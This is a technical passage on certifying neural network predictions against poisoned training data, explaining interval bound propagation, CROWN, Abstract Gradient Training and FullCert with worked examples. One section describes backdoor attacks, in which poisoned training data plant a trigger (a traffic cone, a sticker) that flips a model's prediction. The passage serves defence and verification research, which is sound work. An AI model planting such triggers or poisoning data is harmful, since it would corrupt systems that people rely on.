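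An optimization solver can avoid this looseness. In *MIBP-Cert*, Lorenz and colleagues encode the whole network as a set of equations, with each parameter confined to its interval, and use a solver to find the smallest possible difference between two logits. The procedure returns a class if its logit is never below any other, and abstains otherwise.

The procedure tests every class as the possible prediction, which can take 90 minimizations with ten classes. If Θ contains the nominal parameters, only the nominal prediction can be certified stable, so nine minimizations are enough. Each minimization can still take far longer than interval arithmetic. Solvers can also optimize the margin over the training run, without first enclosing the parameters in a box.

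### When the test input carries a trigger

So far the test input has been fixed, which leaves out backdoor attacks. In these, an attacker poisons the training data so that the model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but makes an error when the input contains a particular pattern, called a trigger. Sosnin and colleagues mention a lane-detection system that misreads lane markings when a traffic cone is in view. A certificate for the image without the cone offers little protection, because the attacker wants that prediction to stay the same.

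Let V(x) be the set of inputs that the attacker could present instead of x. The prediction is certified stable against triggers if

f(x*, θ′) = f(x, θ) for every x* in V(x) and every θ′ in Θ

For certified correctness, the true label y replaces f(x, θ). If the attacker can change each feature by up to ε′, the input becomes a list of intervals, [x − ε′, x + ε′]. The bounds on the logits or margins must then hold for every input in V(x) and every parameter vector in Θ. With such bounds, the tests and their proofs stay the same. Lorenz and colleagues built *FullCert* to give this combined guarantee. The guarantee covers every pairing of a trigger with a model, so it holds even if the attacker designs the trigger after seeing the trained model.

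An uncertain input makes the bounds wider. In the worked example with r = 0.1, let the input vary between 0.8 and 1.2. The hidden value lies in [0.9 × 0.8, 1.1 × 1.2] = [0.72, 1.32]. The first logit can be as low as 1.9 × 0.72 = 1.368 and the second as high as 1.1 × 1.32 = 1.452, so the separate test, which succeeded for the fixed input, now fails. The margin test still succeeds, because the margin is at least 0.8 × 0.72 = 0.576. With triggers, the margin test is also useful for linear classifiers, because all the logits then depend on the same uncertain input.

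V(x) has to match the trigger. If it allows only small changes to every pixel, it does not cover a traffic cone or a sticker. To cover a sticker of 3 × 3 pixels, V(x) can let the nine pixels under the sticker take any value and keep the others fixed. If the sticker could be anywhere on a 28 × 28 image, it has 26 × 26 = 676 possible positions. Each position needs its own check, because a single box covering all of them would let every pixel take any value. The perturbation model for the training data must also allow whatever the attacker does to that data. If it allows only label flips, the certificate does not cover an attacker who also adds the trigger to training images.

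This certificate can fail even if nobody has touched the training data. At n = 0, the problem reduces to ordinary test-time robustness. Sosnin and colleagues tested a classifier that separates normal from abnormal retinal scans. Without any poisoning, allowing each pixel of the test image to change by 0.009 pushed certified accuracy below 50%. They conclude that the model is vulnerable to small changes in its input, but loose bounds could explain part of the drop. They note in their 2024 paper that tighter verification methods could give stronger guarantees. Computing the result at n = 0 as a baseline separates the loss due to the trigger from the loss due to poisoning.

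## How are the logits bounded when every weight is an interval?

The tests on logits and margins need bounds over all of Θ, so when Θ is a box, the forward pass has to run on intervals instead of numbers. Interval bound propagation (IBP) does this one layer at a time, starting from the input. CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018 for networks with fixed weights, works backwards from the output and replaces each ReLU with straight lines. It takes more computation than IBP, and its bounds are often tighter but sometimes looser.

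### Interval bound propagation

Layer k computes W⁽ᵏ⁾z⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾ and applies the ReLU. With interval weights, each term in this sum is a product of two intervals. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, apply the interval rules to each neuron in three steps:

1. Multiply each weight's interval by the interval of the value it receives.
2. Add up the lower ends and, separately, the upper ends, including those of the bias.
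3. Apply the ReLU to both ends of the result.

The first layer receives the test input x, which is an interval of zero width unless the certificate also covers triggers. The last layer has no ReLU, and its output intervals are the bounds on the logits.

For example, take a neuron with weights 1 and −0.5, each uncertain by 0.1. Its inputs are 2 ± 0.2 and 1 ± 0.1. The two products are

- [0.9, 1.1] × [1.8, 2.2] = [1.62, 2.42]
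- [−0.6, −0.4] × [0.9, 1.1] = [−0.66, −0.36]

and their sum is [0.96, 2.06]. The ReLU leaves this interval unchanged because all of it is positive. If the neuron also had a bias in [−1.6, −1.4], the sum would be [−0.64, 0.66] and the ReLU would turn it into [0, 0.66].

### A faster rule for whole matrices

Comparing four products for every single weight is slow on hardware built for matrix multiplication. Most implementations use a slightly looser rule that needs only ordinary matrix products. Write each interval as a centre plus or minus a radius, so that the weights are Wc ± Wr and the incoming values are zc ± zr. The product Wz then lies in the interval with

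centre Wc·zc and radius |Wc|·zr + Wr·(|zc| + zr)

where the bars mean the absolute value of each entry. To see why, write the actual weights as Wc + A and the actual values as zc + B, where no entry of A exceeds Wr in size and no entry of B exceeds zr. The product differs from Wc·zc by Wc·B + A·zc + A·B. These three terms are at most |Wc|·zr, Wr·|zc| and Wr·zr in size, and their sum is the radius.

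For the neuron above, without the bias, the centre is 1 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. The radius is

(1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1) + 0.1 × (2 + 0.2) + 0.1 × (1 + 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 0.58

so the rule gives [0.92, 2.08], where exact interval products gave [0.96, 2.06]. The rule is looser because it makes each product's interval symmetric about the product of the centres, which the true interval usually isn't.

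Rump proved in *Fast and Parallel Interval Arithmetic* (1999) that this rule overestimates the radius by a factor of at most 1.5. The product [0, 2] × [0, 2] reaches that limit. The true interval is [0, 4], with radius 2, but the rule gives 1 ± 3, or [−2, 4].

The formula for Rump's method has three ordinary matrix products, but a fully rigorous program needs four because it computes the centre twice, rounding down once and up once, to cover rounding errors. *Efficient implementation of interval matrix multiplication* (Nguyen, 2012) gives a method that needs nine products and lowers the worst-case factor to 1.18. Sosnin and colleagues say that interval arithmetic takes at most four times as much computation as the ordinary operations, so bounding the logits for one input takes about as much computation as four ordinary predictions.

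Lorenz and colleagues use the same rule in *FullCert* for both convolutional and fully connected layers. They chose intervals partly for speed and partly because two intervals are easier to multiply than two general polytopes.

### Why the intervals widen

The intervals tend to grow much faster than the values inside them, because the positive and negative terms summed in the centre largely cancel, while the radius in the formula is a sum of absolute values, which cannot cancel.

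Suppose every layer has 100 neurons with values of about 1, and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, uncertain by 0.001. This example leaves out the ReLU, which can narrow an interval but never widen it. If the input is known exactly, the first layer's radius is 100 × 0.001 × 1 = 0.1. In the second layer, the incoming radius contributes 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 and the uncertain weights add another 0.11, for a total of 1.11. By the third layer the radius is about 11.3, more than ten times the size of the values, even though each weight is uncertain by only 1%.

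Each layer here multiplies the incoming radius by 10, the sum of the absolute weights into a neuron. This factor is larger in wider layers, even though designers usually shrink the weights in proportion to one over the square root of the layer's size to keep the values about the same. With 400 neurons and weights of ±0.05, the values stay near 1 but the factor rises to 20.

Some of this growth reflects the logits' true range. If the input is fixed and the network has one hidden layer, IBP with exact products computes the exact range of each logit over the box. Each hidden neuron has its own weights, so a single network in the box can have every hidden value and every last-layer weight at its worst case for that logit.

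IBP also loses information once there is a second hidden layer, because it treats that layer's neurons as independent even though they all depend on the same first-layer values.

### How CROWN keeps track of shared values

CROWN keeps more of this information by bounding each neuron with a linear function of the layer before it. Suppose a neuron's value before the ReLU, a, lies in [l, u]. If l is at least 0, the ReLU changes nothing, and if u is at most 0, the output is always 0. If l < 0 < u, the output lies between two lines:

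u·a / (u − l) ≤ ReLU(a) ≤ u·(a − l) / (u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph on [l, u], and the lower line runs parallel to it through the origin. Any other line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 also works as the lower line.

To get an upper bound on the output, CROWN replaces each neuron with its upper line if the coefficient multiplying it is positive and with its lower line if the coefficient is negative. It then writes a in terms of the previous layer, collects terms, and repeats until only the input is left. For a lower bound, it swaps the two lines. To bound a margin directly, the calculation starts with a coefficient of 1 for the predicted class and −1 for its rival.

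Consider again the small network with output ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(a + b), where a and b lie in [0, 2]. The true range is [−4, 0], but IBP gives [−4, 2]. Here a − b lies in [−2, 2], so its upper line is ½(a − b + 2). The sum a + b is never negative, so its ReLU changes nothing. The output is therefore at most

½(a − b + 2) − (a + b) = 1 − ½a − 1½b

which is largest at a = b = 0, where it equals 1. The lower bound is still −4. CROWN narrows the interval to [−4, 1] because it combines the terms in a and b before putting in their ranges.

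### When a weight may be positive or negative

If the weights are intervals, so are the coefficients. This causes no difficulty as long as each coefficient has a definite sign. In the same network, let the output be v₁·ReLU(a − b) + v₂·ReLU(a + b), with v₁ in [0.9, 1.1] and v₂ in [−1.1, −0.9]. The upper bound becomes

(½v₁ + v₂)·a + (v₂ − ½v₁)·b + v₁

The coefficient of a lies in [−0.65, −0.35] and that of b in [−1.65, −1.35]. Both are negative, so the upper bound is largest at a = b = 0, where it equals 1.1. IBP gives an upper bound of 2.2, and the true maximum is 0.4.

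For the lower bound, IBP is tighter than CROWN. IBP gives −4.4, which is exact, while CROWN with the parallel line gives −0.65 × 2 − 1.65 × 2 = −4.6. CROWN's value is too low because it combines the minimums of both coefficients, although the first occurs when v₁ is 0.9 and the second when v₁ is 1.1. Both methods' intervals are valid, so their overlap, [−4.4, 1.1], is also valid.

The difficulty arises when a coefficient's interval spans zero. Suppose a hidden neuron's output h lies in [0, 2] and its coefficient A lies in [−0.1, 0.3]. An upper bound must use the neuron's upper line if A is 0.3 and its lower line if A is −0.1, so neither line gives a valid upper bound for the whole interval. Intervals often span zero because many weights in a trained network are close to zero.

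Sosnin and colleagues, who extended CROWN to interval weights in their 2024 paper, stop substituting at such a neuron and use a constant bound for it. For an upper bound, the rule is:

- A entirely positive: use the upper line.
- A entirely negative: use the lower line.
- A spans zero: treat the neuron's output as the interval [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)] and add A × [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)] to the total.

In the example, the third case adds [−0.1, 0.3] × [0, 2] = [−0.2, 0.6]. The bound no longer reflects how h depends on the input, but it is sound.

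The formulas in their appendix don't quite implement this rule. Each line has the form α(a + β), and for a neuron whose coefficient spans zero, the formulas set α to 0 and store the constant bound in β. Because α multiplies β, the neuron's contribution disappears. For a network whose only output is A·h, the printed formulas would give an upper bound of 0, although A = 0.3 and h = 2 produce 0.6. An implementation has to add the third case separately.

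With that correction, the upper bound for a network with m layers has a closed form. It is the upper end of the interval

Λ⁽⁰⁾x + Σₖ Λ⁽ᵏ⁾(b⁽ᵏ⁾ + Δ⁽ᵏ⁾) + C, with k running from 1 to m

Here Λ⁽ᵏ⁾ holds the interval coefficients that the substitution produces at layer k, and Δ⁽ᵏ⁾ holds the offsets β of the chosen lines. C is the sum of the contributions of the neurons whose coefficients span zero. The calculation starts at the output, where Λ⁽ᵐ⁾ = 1 and Δ⁽ᵐ⁾ = 0. To go back one layer, it multiplies Λ⁽ᵏ⁾ by W⁽ᵏ⁾ and then by the slopes of the chosen lines. All products and sums follow the interval rules. The lower bound has the same form with the lines swapped.

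### Which bounds are tighter

CROWN has a clear advantage over IBP when the weights are fixed, because it keeps track of shared values. Sosnin and colleagues point out that the order of multiplication also matters when the weights are intervals, and that IBP and CROWN multiply in opposite orders. Two small cases show how either method can give the tighter bounds.

In the first example, a − a with a in [1, 2], interval arithmetic returns [−1, 1]. CROWN combines the coefficients before computing the bounds and gets the exact answer, (1 − 1)a = 0.

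In the second example, the inputs x₁ and x₂ are both known to be 1, and the output is v(x₁ − x₂) with an uncertain weight v in [0, 1]. IBP first computes x₁ − x₂ = 0, so it gets the exact output, 0. CROWN first multiplies v into the two coefficients, which become [0, 1] and [−1, 0], so its bound on the output is [−1, 1].

CROWN therefore tends to do well when the uncertainty enters early, as in test-time verification, while IBP tends to do well when early values are exact and later weights are uncertain. In certificates for changes to training data, every layer's weights are uncertain, so neither method is always better.

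Sosnin and colleagues compared IBP and CROWN on a dataset of household electricity use. They trained networks of different depths and widths, computed Θ with each method in the forward pass, and measured the average width of the final parameter intervals. CROWN gave narrower intervals for deeper networks, while IBP could be better for shallow, wide ones. This is consistent with the fact that CROWN cannot improve on IBP with exact products when the input is fixed and there is one hidden layer. The comparison did not measure the number of certified predictions. In their other experiments, they ran both methods and kept the tighter bound for each quantity.

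### What the bounds cost

For a network with m layers of n neurons, an ordinary forward pass takes time proportional to mn² per input. IBP takes about four times as long, so its time grows at the same rate. CROWN's time grows as m²n³ because it needs an interval [l, u] for every hidden neuron before it can draw that neuron's lines. It therefore runs a separate backward calculation for each layer, each involving up to m products of n × n matrices. CROWN's time relative to an ordinary pass grows with mn, which is 300 for three layers of 100 neurons. Interval weights multiply CROWN's time by up to four more.

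A common compromise is to compute the hidden-layer intervals with IBP and run CROWN's backward calculation only once, from the output. The auto_LiRPA library, which derives bounds automatically for general computational graphs, offers this hybrid as well as pure IBP and pure CROWN. With c classes, the backward calculation takes time proportional to cmn², so it is not much slower than IBP when there are few classes.

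For a certificate on one test input, even full CROWN is usually affordable. Computing Θ is more demanding, because the forward pass must be bounded for every training example at every step. Sosnin and colleagues report the time per training step, including the bounds on the gradients:

| Dataset | With bounds | Ordinary training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity | 0.25 s | 0.12 s | 2.1 |
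| Handwritten digits | 1.6 s | 1.1 s | 1.5 |
| Retinal scans | 0.96 s | 0.10 s | 9.6 |
| Driving video | 53 s | 42 s | 1.3 |

They describe the typical overhead as less than double, which leaves out the retinal scans. The trained parts of these models were also small. They trained a linear model with 32 features on the digits, and only the final, fully connected layers on the scans and driving video. The timings therefore give little idea of how long CROWN would take in a large network.

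CROWN could in principle also bound the gradients, since it works for any chain of functions that have linear bounds. Sosnin and colleagues use IBP instead because linear bounds on the gradient of the loss are often very loose. For classifiers, that gradient depends on the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities. A probability lies between 0 and 1, but a sloped line that stays above the softmax over a wide range of logits has to rise above 1 somewhere. They cite work showing that such linear bounds can be orders of magnitude looser than the constant bounds 0 and 1. They got the tightest results with IBP or CROWN in the forward pass and IBP in the backward pass.

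### Earlier uses of interval weights

Researchers put intervals on weights before anyone used them to certify training. Sosnin and colleagues note that work from 2019 propagated linear bounds with interval parameters to make certificates sound despite rounding errors.

In *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (2020), Weng, Zhao and colleagues look for the largest ε such that a trained network's prediction on a given input stays correct when every weight moves by up to ε. They had in mind attackers who alter the weights stored in a device's memory, and engineers who round weights to a few bits so that a model fits on a phone.

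If only one layer's weights can change, the values entering that layer are fixed, and CROWN's lines give bounds on the logits that are linear in the uncertain weights. The worst case then has a simple formula, and a bisection search finds the largest ε that passes the test. If two layers can change, their effects multiply, so Weng and colleagues switch to intervals at the second layer. Their upper bound at that layer is the centre-and-radius rule with every weight radius equal to ε.

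A proof that a prediction stays correct when every parameter moves by at most ε also certifies it against changes to the training data, if the proof covers all layers and biases and every interval in Θ stays within ε of the nominal value. But using a single ε for all parameters is loose when some intervals in Θ are much wider than others. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) gives worst-case bounds on the margin between two classes when one layer, several layers or all layers can move. It also uses this analysis to design a training loss that makes networks less sensitive to weight changes.

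Wicker and colleagues began using interval weights in their work on Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights, called the posterior, instead of a single value for each weight. They wanted a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that a network drawn from the posterior behaves safely on every input in some region. Their method draws a weight vector, puts a box around it, and uses IBP or linear bounds to check whether every network in the box is safe. It keeps the boxes that pass, merges those that overlap, and adds up their probabilities.

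For a posterior in which the weights are independent and normally distributed, a box's probability is the product of the probabilities of its intervals, so large networks need wide intervals to keep that probability high. With a million weights, a box has a probability of 0.9 only if each interval contains all but about a ten-millionth of its weight's distribution, which requires it to extend more than five standard deviations on either side of the mean.

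Their linear bounds also avoid the problem of unknown signs. If a weight w lies in [wL, wU] and a value z is at least zL, then (w − wL)(z − zL) cannot be negative. Multiplying this out gives

w·z ≥ wL·z + zL·w − wL·zL

and a similar argument gives an upper bound. The right-hand side is linear in both w and z, and its coefficients are known numbers, so it is always clear which line to use for z. The price is that the final bound has to carry a coefficient for every uncertain weight as well as for every input.

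Wicker and colleagues compared IBP with these linear bounds on four properties of a network that advises pilots how to avoid a collision. The network has one hidden layer of 512 neurons. The first two properties require "descend" or "climb" to be the top advice throughout certain regions, and the other two require that it never be the top advice in certain regions. The table gives the guaranteed probability that each property holds.

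| Property | IBP | Time | Linear bounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "descend" | 0.9739 | 136 s | 0.9798 | 723 s |
| Always "climb" | 0.9701 | 117 s | 0.9867 | 628 s |
| Never "descend" | 0.9999 | 26 s | 0.9999 | 139 s |
| Never "climb" | 0.9999 | 26 s | 0.9999 | 148 s |

The linear bounds took about five times as long. They cut the uncertified probability from 3.0% to 1.3% for the "climb" property but didn't reduce it for the last two properties. Linear bounds could help more here than for a single test input, because each property covers a whole region of inputs, so the input was uncertain as well as the weights.

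A Bayesian neural network normally predicts by averaging over the posterior. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) bounds this average with the same boxes. If a box has posterior probability 0.9 and every network in it gives a class a probability of at least 0.8, the average for that class is at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, even if every network outside the box gives it zero.

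In the Bayesian setting, the analyst chooses the boxes. If a box fails the check, a smaller one may pass, though it covers less of the posterior. When certifying against changes to the training data, the analyst can't shrink Θ freely, because it has to contain every reachable parameter vector. If the logit bounds over Θ are too wide, the analyst has to either bound the logits more tightly or find a smaller Θ that still contains all of these vectors.

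## Where does the set of possible parameters come from, and what does it assume?

Abstract Gradient Training (AGT) builds Θ alongside ordinary training. It keeps a box of parameters, which starts as a single point because training begins from the same initial parameters for every allowed dataset. At each gradient step, AGT updates the box to contain all the parameters that the allowed changes to the data could have produced so far. The box after the last step is Θ.

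The proof that Θ contains every reachable parameter vector is by induction, so it is enough to bound one gradient step correctly. Suppose the box after t − 1 steps contains every vector that training could have reached. If AGT's bounds on the next gradient hold for every vector in this box and every allowed version of the next batch, then the box after step t contains every vector reachable in t steps.

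### Bounding the gradient for one example

Sosnin and colleagues bound each training example's gradient in the order in which ordinary training computes it.

1. Forward pass: IBP or CROWN bounds the values in every layer, as it does for a test input. If the perturbation model lets the example's features move by up to ε, the input is the interval [x − ε, x + ε].
2. Loss derivative: interval arithmetic bounds the derivative of the loss ℓ with respect to the network's output ŷ. For the squared error (ŷ − y)², this is 2(ŷ − y).
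3. Backward pass: the chain rule carries the derivative back through the layers, with an interval for every quantity.

For layer k, the backward pass uses these formulas:

- ∂ℓ/∂W⁽ᵏ⁾ = (∂ℓ/∂ẑ⁽ᵏ⁾)(z⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾)ᵀ and ∂ℓ/∂b⁽ᵏ⁾ = ∂ℓ/∂ẑ⁽ᵏ⁾
- ∂ℓ/∂z⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ = (W⁽ᵏ⁾)ᵀ ∂ℓ/∂ẑ⁽ᵏ⁾
- ∂ℓ/∂ẑ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ = ReLU′(ẑ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾) ∘ ∂ℓ/∂z⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾

The symbol ∘ means entrywise multiplication. ReLU′ is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive inputs, so its interval is [0, 1] when the interval for ẑ spans zero.

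For example, take a network with one hidden neuron, h = ReLU(vx), and output ŷ = wh. Let x = 1 and y = 1, with v in [0.9, 1.1] and w in [1.9, 2.1]. Then

- h lies in [0.9, 1.1] and ŷ in [1.71, 2.31]
- 2(ŷ − y) lies in [1.42, 2.62]
- ∂ℓ/∂w = 2(ŷ − y)h lies in [1.28, 2.88]
- ∂ℓ/∂v = 2(ŷ − y)wx lies in [2.70, 5.50]

At the centre of the box, the two gradients are 2 and 4. The weights are uncertain by at most 10%, but the gradients by roughly 40%.

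Classifiers usually train with the cross-entropy loss, whose derivative with respect to the logits is p − y. Here p holds the softmax probabilities, and y has a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other class. If the logit of class i lies in [Lᵢ, Uᵢ], its probability is lowest when its own logit is lowest and all the others are highest:

1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(Uⱼ − Lᵢ)) ≤ pᵢ ≤ 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(Lⱼ − Uᵢ)), with j running over the other classes

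Lorenz and colleagues prove that these bounds are tight for each probability taken alone. They also note that the exponential of any number above 88 overflows to infinity in the usual 32-bit arithmetic, so their program first subtracts a constant from the logits, using a different constant for each bound.

A label flip makes the derivative very uncertain, because the entries of y can lie anywhere in [0, 1]. In a test on a two-dimensional dataset, Sosnin and colleagues (2024) found that five label flips loosened the bounds about as much as small changes to the features of 200 points.

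### Combining the gradients in a batch

Ordinary training averages the gradients of the b examples in a batch. For each parameter separately, AGT bounds this average when up to n of the examples may have changed. Let lᵢ and uᵢ be the lower and upper bounds on example i's gradient when the parameters can be anywhere in the current box but the example is unaltered. Let SEMax[k] be the sum of the k largest values in a list, and SEMin[k] the sum of the k smallest.

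In a small example, the model is a single number θ, which it predicts for every input, and the training data are the four measurements 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0. The squared error on a measurement y has gradient 2(θ − y), so at θ = 1 the four gradients are −1, 0, 1 and 2, and their average is 0.5. With a learning rate α of 0.1 and all four measurements in one batch, one step of ordinary training from θ = 1 gives 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

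**Removal.** The average is highest if the n smallest gradients disappear and lowest if the n largest do. It therefore lies between

Δ_L = SEMin[b − n]{lᵢ} / (b − n) and Δ_U = SEMax[b − n]{uᵢ} / (b − n)

Removing fewer than n points gives an average within the same range. AGT then updates the parameter's interval. Because training subtracts the gradient, the highest gradient gives the lowest parameter:

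θ_L ← θ_L − αΔ_U and θ_U ← θ_U − αΔ_L

In the example with n = 1, removing the gradient −1 raises the average to 1, and removing the gradient 2 lowers it to 0. After the step, θ lies in [0.9, 1.0].

Sosnin and colleagues describe the entries in SEMax as "sorted by magnitude", but their proof sorts them by value, and only sorting by value is sound. The three gradients with the largest magnitudes are −1, 1 and 2. Their average is about 0.67, which can't be an upper bound because removing the −1 gives an average of 1.

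**Replacement.** An arbitrary new point can have an arbitrarily large gradient. If someone replaces the measurement 0 with −1,000, its gradient becomes 2,002 and one step moves θ from 1 to −49.05. To prevent this, training has to clip the gradients: it sets every entry above κ to κ and every entry below −κ to −κ, for each example separately. With lᵢ and uᵢ now bounding the clipped gradients, the average lies between

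Δ_L = (SEMin[b − n]{lᵢ} − nκ) / b and Δ_U = (SEMax[b − n]{uᵢ} + nκ) / b

With κ = 2 and n = 1, clipping does not change the four original gradients. The highest average is (0 + 1 + 2 + 2)/4 = 1.25 and the lowest is (−1 + 0 + 1 − 2)/4 = −0.5, so θ lies in [0.875, 1.05].

These bounds also hold when up to n points are removed without replacement or up to n new points are added to the batch, provided training clips gradients in those cases too. No clipped gradient exceeds κ, so adding n copies of κ to the b − n largest gradients cannot lower their average. The Θ computed for replacement therefore covers removal as well, even though replacement keeps the dataset size fixed.

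Private training usually clips the length of the whole gradient vector, which preserves its direction. AGT clips each entry separately because this works better with intervals, but it can change the gradient's direction. For example, with κ = 2, the gradient (10, 1) becomes (2, 1).

**Bounded change.** Let l′ᵢ and u′ᵢ be wider bounds that also let example i change within the limits ε and ν. Changing this example can raise the upper bound on the sum by u′ᵢ − uᵢ, and the worst case takes the n largest such increases:

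Δ_L = (Σlᵢ + SEMin[n]{l′ᵢ − lᵢ}) / b and Δ_U = (Σuᵢ + SEMax[n]{u′ᵢ − uᵢ}) / b

If one of the four measurements can move by up to 0.25, its gradient can move by up to 0.5. The average gradient then lies in [0.375, 0.625] and θ in [0.9375, 0.9625]. This method needs no clipping, because the limits on the data also limit the gradients.

AGT encloses the allowed inputs in a box even if the perturbation model limits features by a different distance measure. For Euclidean distance and an image of 784 pixels, the corners of this box are √784 = 28 times as far from the original image as the perturbation model allows.

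For all three perturbation models, AGT needs separate gradient bounds for every example and every parameter, whereas ordinary training needs only the sum of the gradients over examples. Sosnin and colleagues note that selecting the largest values takes time proportional to b for each parameter and runs efficiently on graphics processors.

### Why the box is too large

With one parameter and an exactly known starting point, the three intervals above are exact. The bounds become loose at the second step. Suppose again that one measurement may be missing, so θ lies in [0.9, 1.0] after the first step. The highest possible average gradient is 1, and AGT subtracts a tenth of it from the lower end of the interval to get 0.8. But the average gradient can be 1 only if θ is 1.0. If θ is 0.9, it is at most 0.8, so the lowest value training can reach is 0.82.

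The error compounds, as the widths of the exact range and of AGT's interval show:

| Steps | Exact width | AGT's width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 2.60 |
| 20 | 0.49 | 18.7 |

On this problem, each step of ordinary training on the same data shrinks the gap between different parameter values by a fifth. AGT's bounds don't reflect this, because AGT treats the parameter and its gradient as independent. Lorenz and colleagues point out that subtracting one interval from another adds their radii, so a parameter's interval can never narrow during training. They also analyse a simplified problem with a single optimum, and conclude that interval training starts to diverge once the box contains the optimum.

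**AGT picks the n most harmful points separately for each parameter**, although a real change to the data involves the same n points for every parameter. Suppose the example has a second parameter, also starting at 1, for which the four points have gradients 2, 1, 0 and −1. Each point's two gradients add up to 1, so whichever point is removed, the two averages also add up to 1 and the new parameters add up to 1.9. AGT's box lets each parameter range over [0.9, 1.0] independently, so it contains the corner (1, 1), which no removal can produce.

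**AGT allows n changes in every batch, without tracking changes in earlier ones.** This is sound, because a dataset with at most n changes has at most n in any batch. But if an epoch (one pass through the data) has 100 batches and n is 5, the calculation allows for 500 changes per epoch, while the certificate covers only five changes to the dataset. AGT also allows different points to be missing in each epoch. Training on the whole dataset as one batch avoids the overcounting within an epoch but not between epochs.

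**Interval bounds on the softmax ignore the fact that probabilities add up to 1.** With three classes and every logit in [−1, 1], each probability lies in [0.06, 0.79]. Each bound is tight on its own, but the three upper bounds add up to 2.36. If a hidden neuron has a weight of exactly 1 to each of the three logits, its gradient is the sum of the entries of p − y, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and y is the one-hot label. This sum is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives the range [−0.81, 1.36]. Sosnin and colleagues report weaker guarantees for cross-entropy with several classes than for two-class problems or regression.

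They also found that useful guarantees often need larger batches or fewer epochs than usual. Batch size matters because, under the replacement formula, one step widens a parameter's interval by at most 4αnκ/b if the gradients are known exactly. For handwritten digits, they put all 60,000 training images in one batch and trained for only three steps.

*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) uses AGT to bound how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. These bounds also become looser in deeper networks and with longer training. For small classifiers trained on top of language models, a smaller clipping value κ gave tighter bounds. But clipping also changes the trained model, so the smallest κ isn't always best. For retinal scans, Sosnin and colleagues found that a larger κ could raise certified accuracy, though it lowered the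 nominal model's accuracy.

Optimization solvers can remove much of this looseness by keeping track of which points changed, but they take far more computation.

### How FullCert differs

*FullCert* also runs training on intervals, but under a different perturbation model, in which every feature of every training point may move by up to ε and the labels stay fixed. The method averages all the gradient intervals and doesn't need to pick out the worst points, because there is no budget n. AGT's formula for bounded changes reduces to the same average when n equals the batch size, since the n largest increases then cover the whole batch.

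Neither perturbation model is simply stronger. *FullCert* covers a tiny change to the whole dataset, such as a slight error in every sensor reading, but not a single flipped label. AGT can handle both kinds of change, but with a small n it covers a few large changes and not a small change everywhere.

The lack of a budget also affects the choice of batch size. With a fixed n, altered points make up a smaller share of a larger batch. If every point can move, that share is the same at any batch size, and Lorenz and colleagues found that certified accuracy hardly changed between batches of 50 and 1,000 points.

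FullCert's forward pass uses only intervals, while AGT can also use CROWN. FullCert introduced its own library, BoundFlow, because standard software doesn't support training with interval parameters. Training a small network took 7.6 seconds with BoundFlow and 0.5 seconds without bounds. FullCert attributes part of the difference to BoundFlow being less optimized than standard software, since interval training needs only a constant factor more computation.

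In their analysis, fewer and smaller steps are better, but training usually needs more steps when they are smaller. They tested learning rates from 0.01 to 10, and certified accuracy was highest at 1.0. They suggest that training with larger steps reached the optimum sooner, leaving less time for looseness to accumulate.

### The same start, order and settings

A certificate applies to a real training run only if the run uses the same initial parameters, order of examples and settings as the calculation. Sosnin and colleagues state this condition for their certificates and say that fixing these choices isolates the effect of the data. An attacker may know all these choices but must not be able to influence them.

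The order is easy to change by accident. If a company deletes one record and retrains with the same random seed, shuffling the remaining N − 1 records may put them in completely different batches. To match the certificate, the program has to keep each remaining record in its old batch and leave a gap where the deleted one was.

Settings can also depend on the data. If a team picks its learning rate by trying several values on an altered dataset, the alteration may change which value it picks. The certificate covers training with one learning rate, not the process of choosing it.

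If one of these assumptions fails, the certificate still proves that changing the data could not have changed the prediction with everything else held fixed, but it does not cover a model retrained with a new seed.

Sosnin and colleagues note that one can relax these assumptions, but doing so takes more computation and loosens the bounds. AGT can start from a box of initial parameters instead of a point, but this box also grows during training. In the example with four measurements, starting from [0.9, 1.1] instead of 1 widens the final interval by 1.24 after ten steps, whereas ordinary training would have shrunk the initial difference of 0.2 to about 0.02. For a short list of seeds or learning rates, it is simpler to compute a separate Θ for each and certify the prediction only if every Θ gives the same label.

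The certificate also depends on the optimizer. Both AGT papers say the method works for any gradient-based optimizer, including Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, but they give formulas only for plain gradient descent. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so it would need a rule for dividing intervals, which Sosnin and colleagues leave out.

### Clipping in the deployed run

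Under replacement, Θ describes models trained with every gradient clipped at κ. Sosnin and colleagues state that the nominal model must therefore be trained with the same clipping. They add that per-example gradient clipping is already common, for example in private training. Removal and bounded changes don't require clipping, so certificates for them can apply to ordinary training.

If the deployed model was trained without clipping, the certificate still holds for the clipped model, but the two models may give different labels. The operator can check whether each of the deployed model's parameters lies within its interval in Θ. If they all do, the deployed model gives the certified label, because every vector in Θ does. Even then, the certificate doesn't cover the models that unclipped training on altered data would have produced.

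If no gradient exceeded κ during training, clipping would have changed nothing, so the deployed model is the nominal model. The certificate then compares this model with models trained with clipping on altered data.

### Clean pretraining and preprocessing

Several experiments certify only the last part of training. For retinal scans, Sosnin and colleagues first trained a whole network on three of the four classes of scan, then added the fourth and trained only the final layer with AGT. For film reviews, they used GPT-2, an existing language model, to turn each review into a list of 768 numbers, then trained a small network on these lists. Lorenz and colleagues started some runs from models they had pretrained on 100 unaltered examples.

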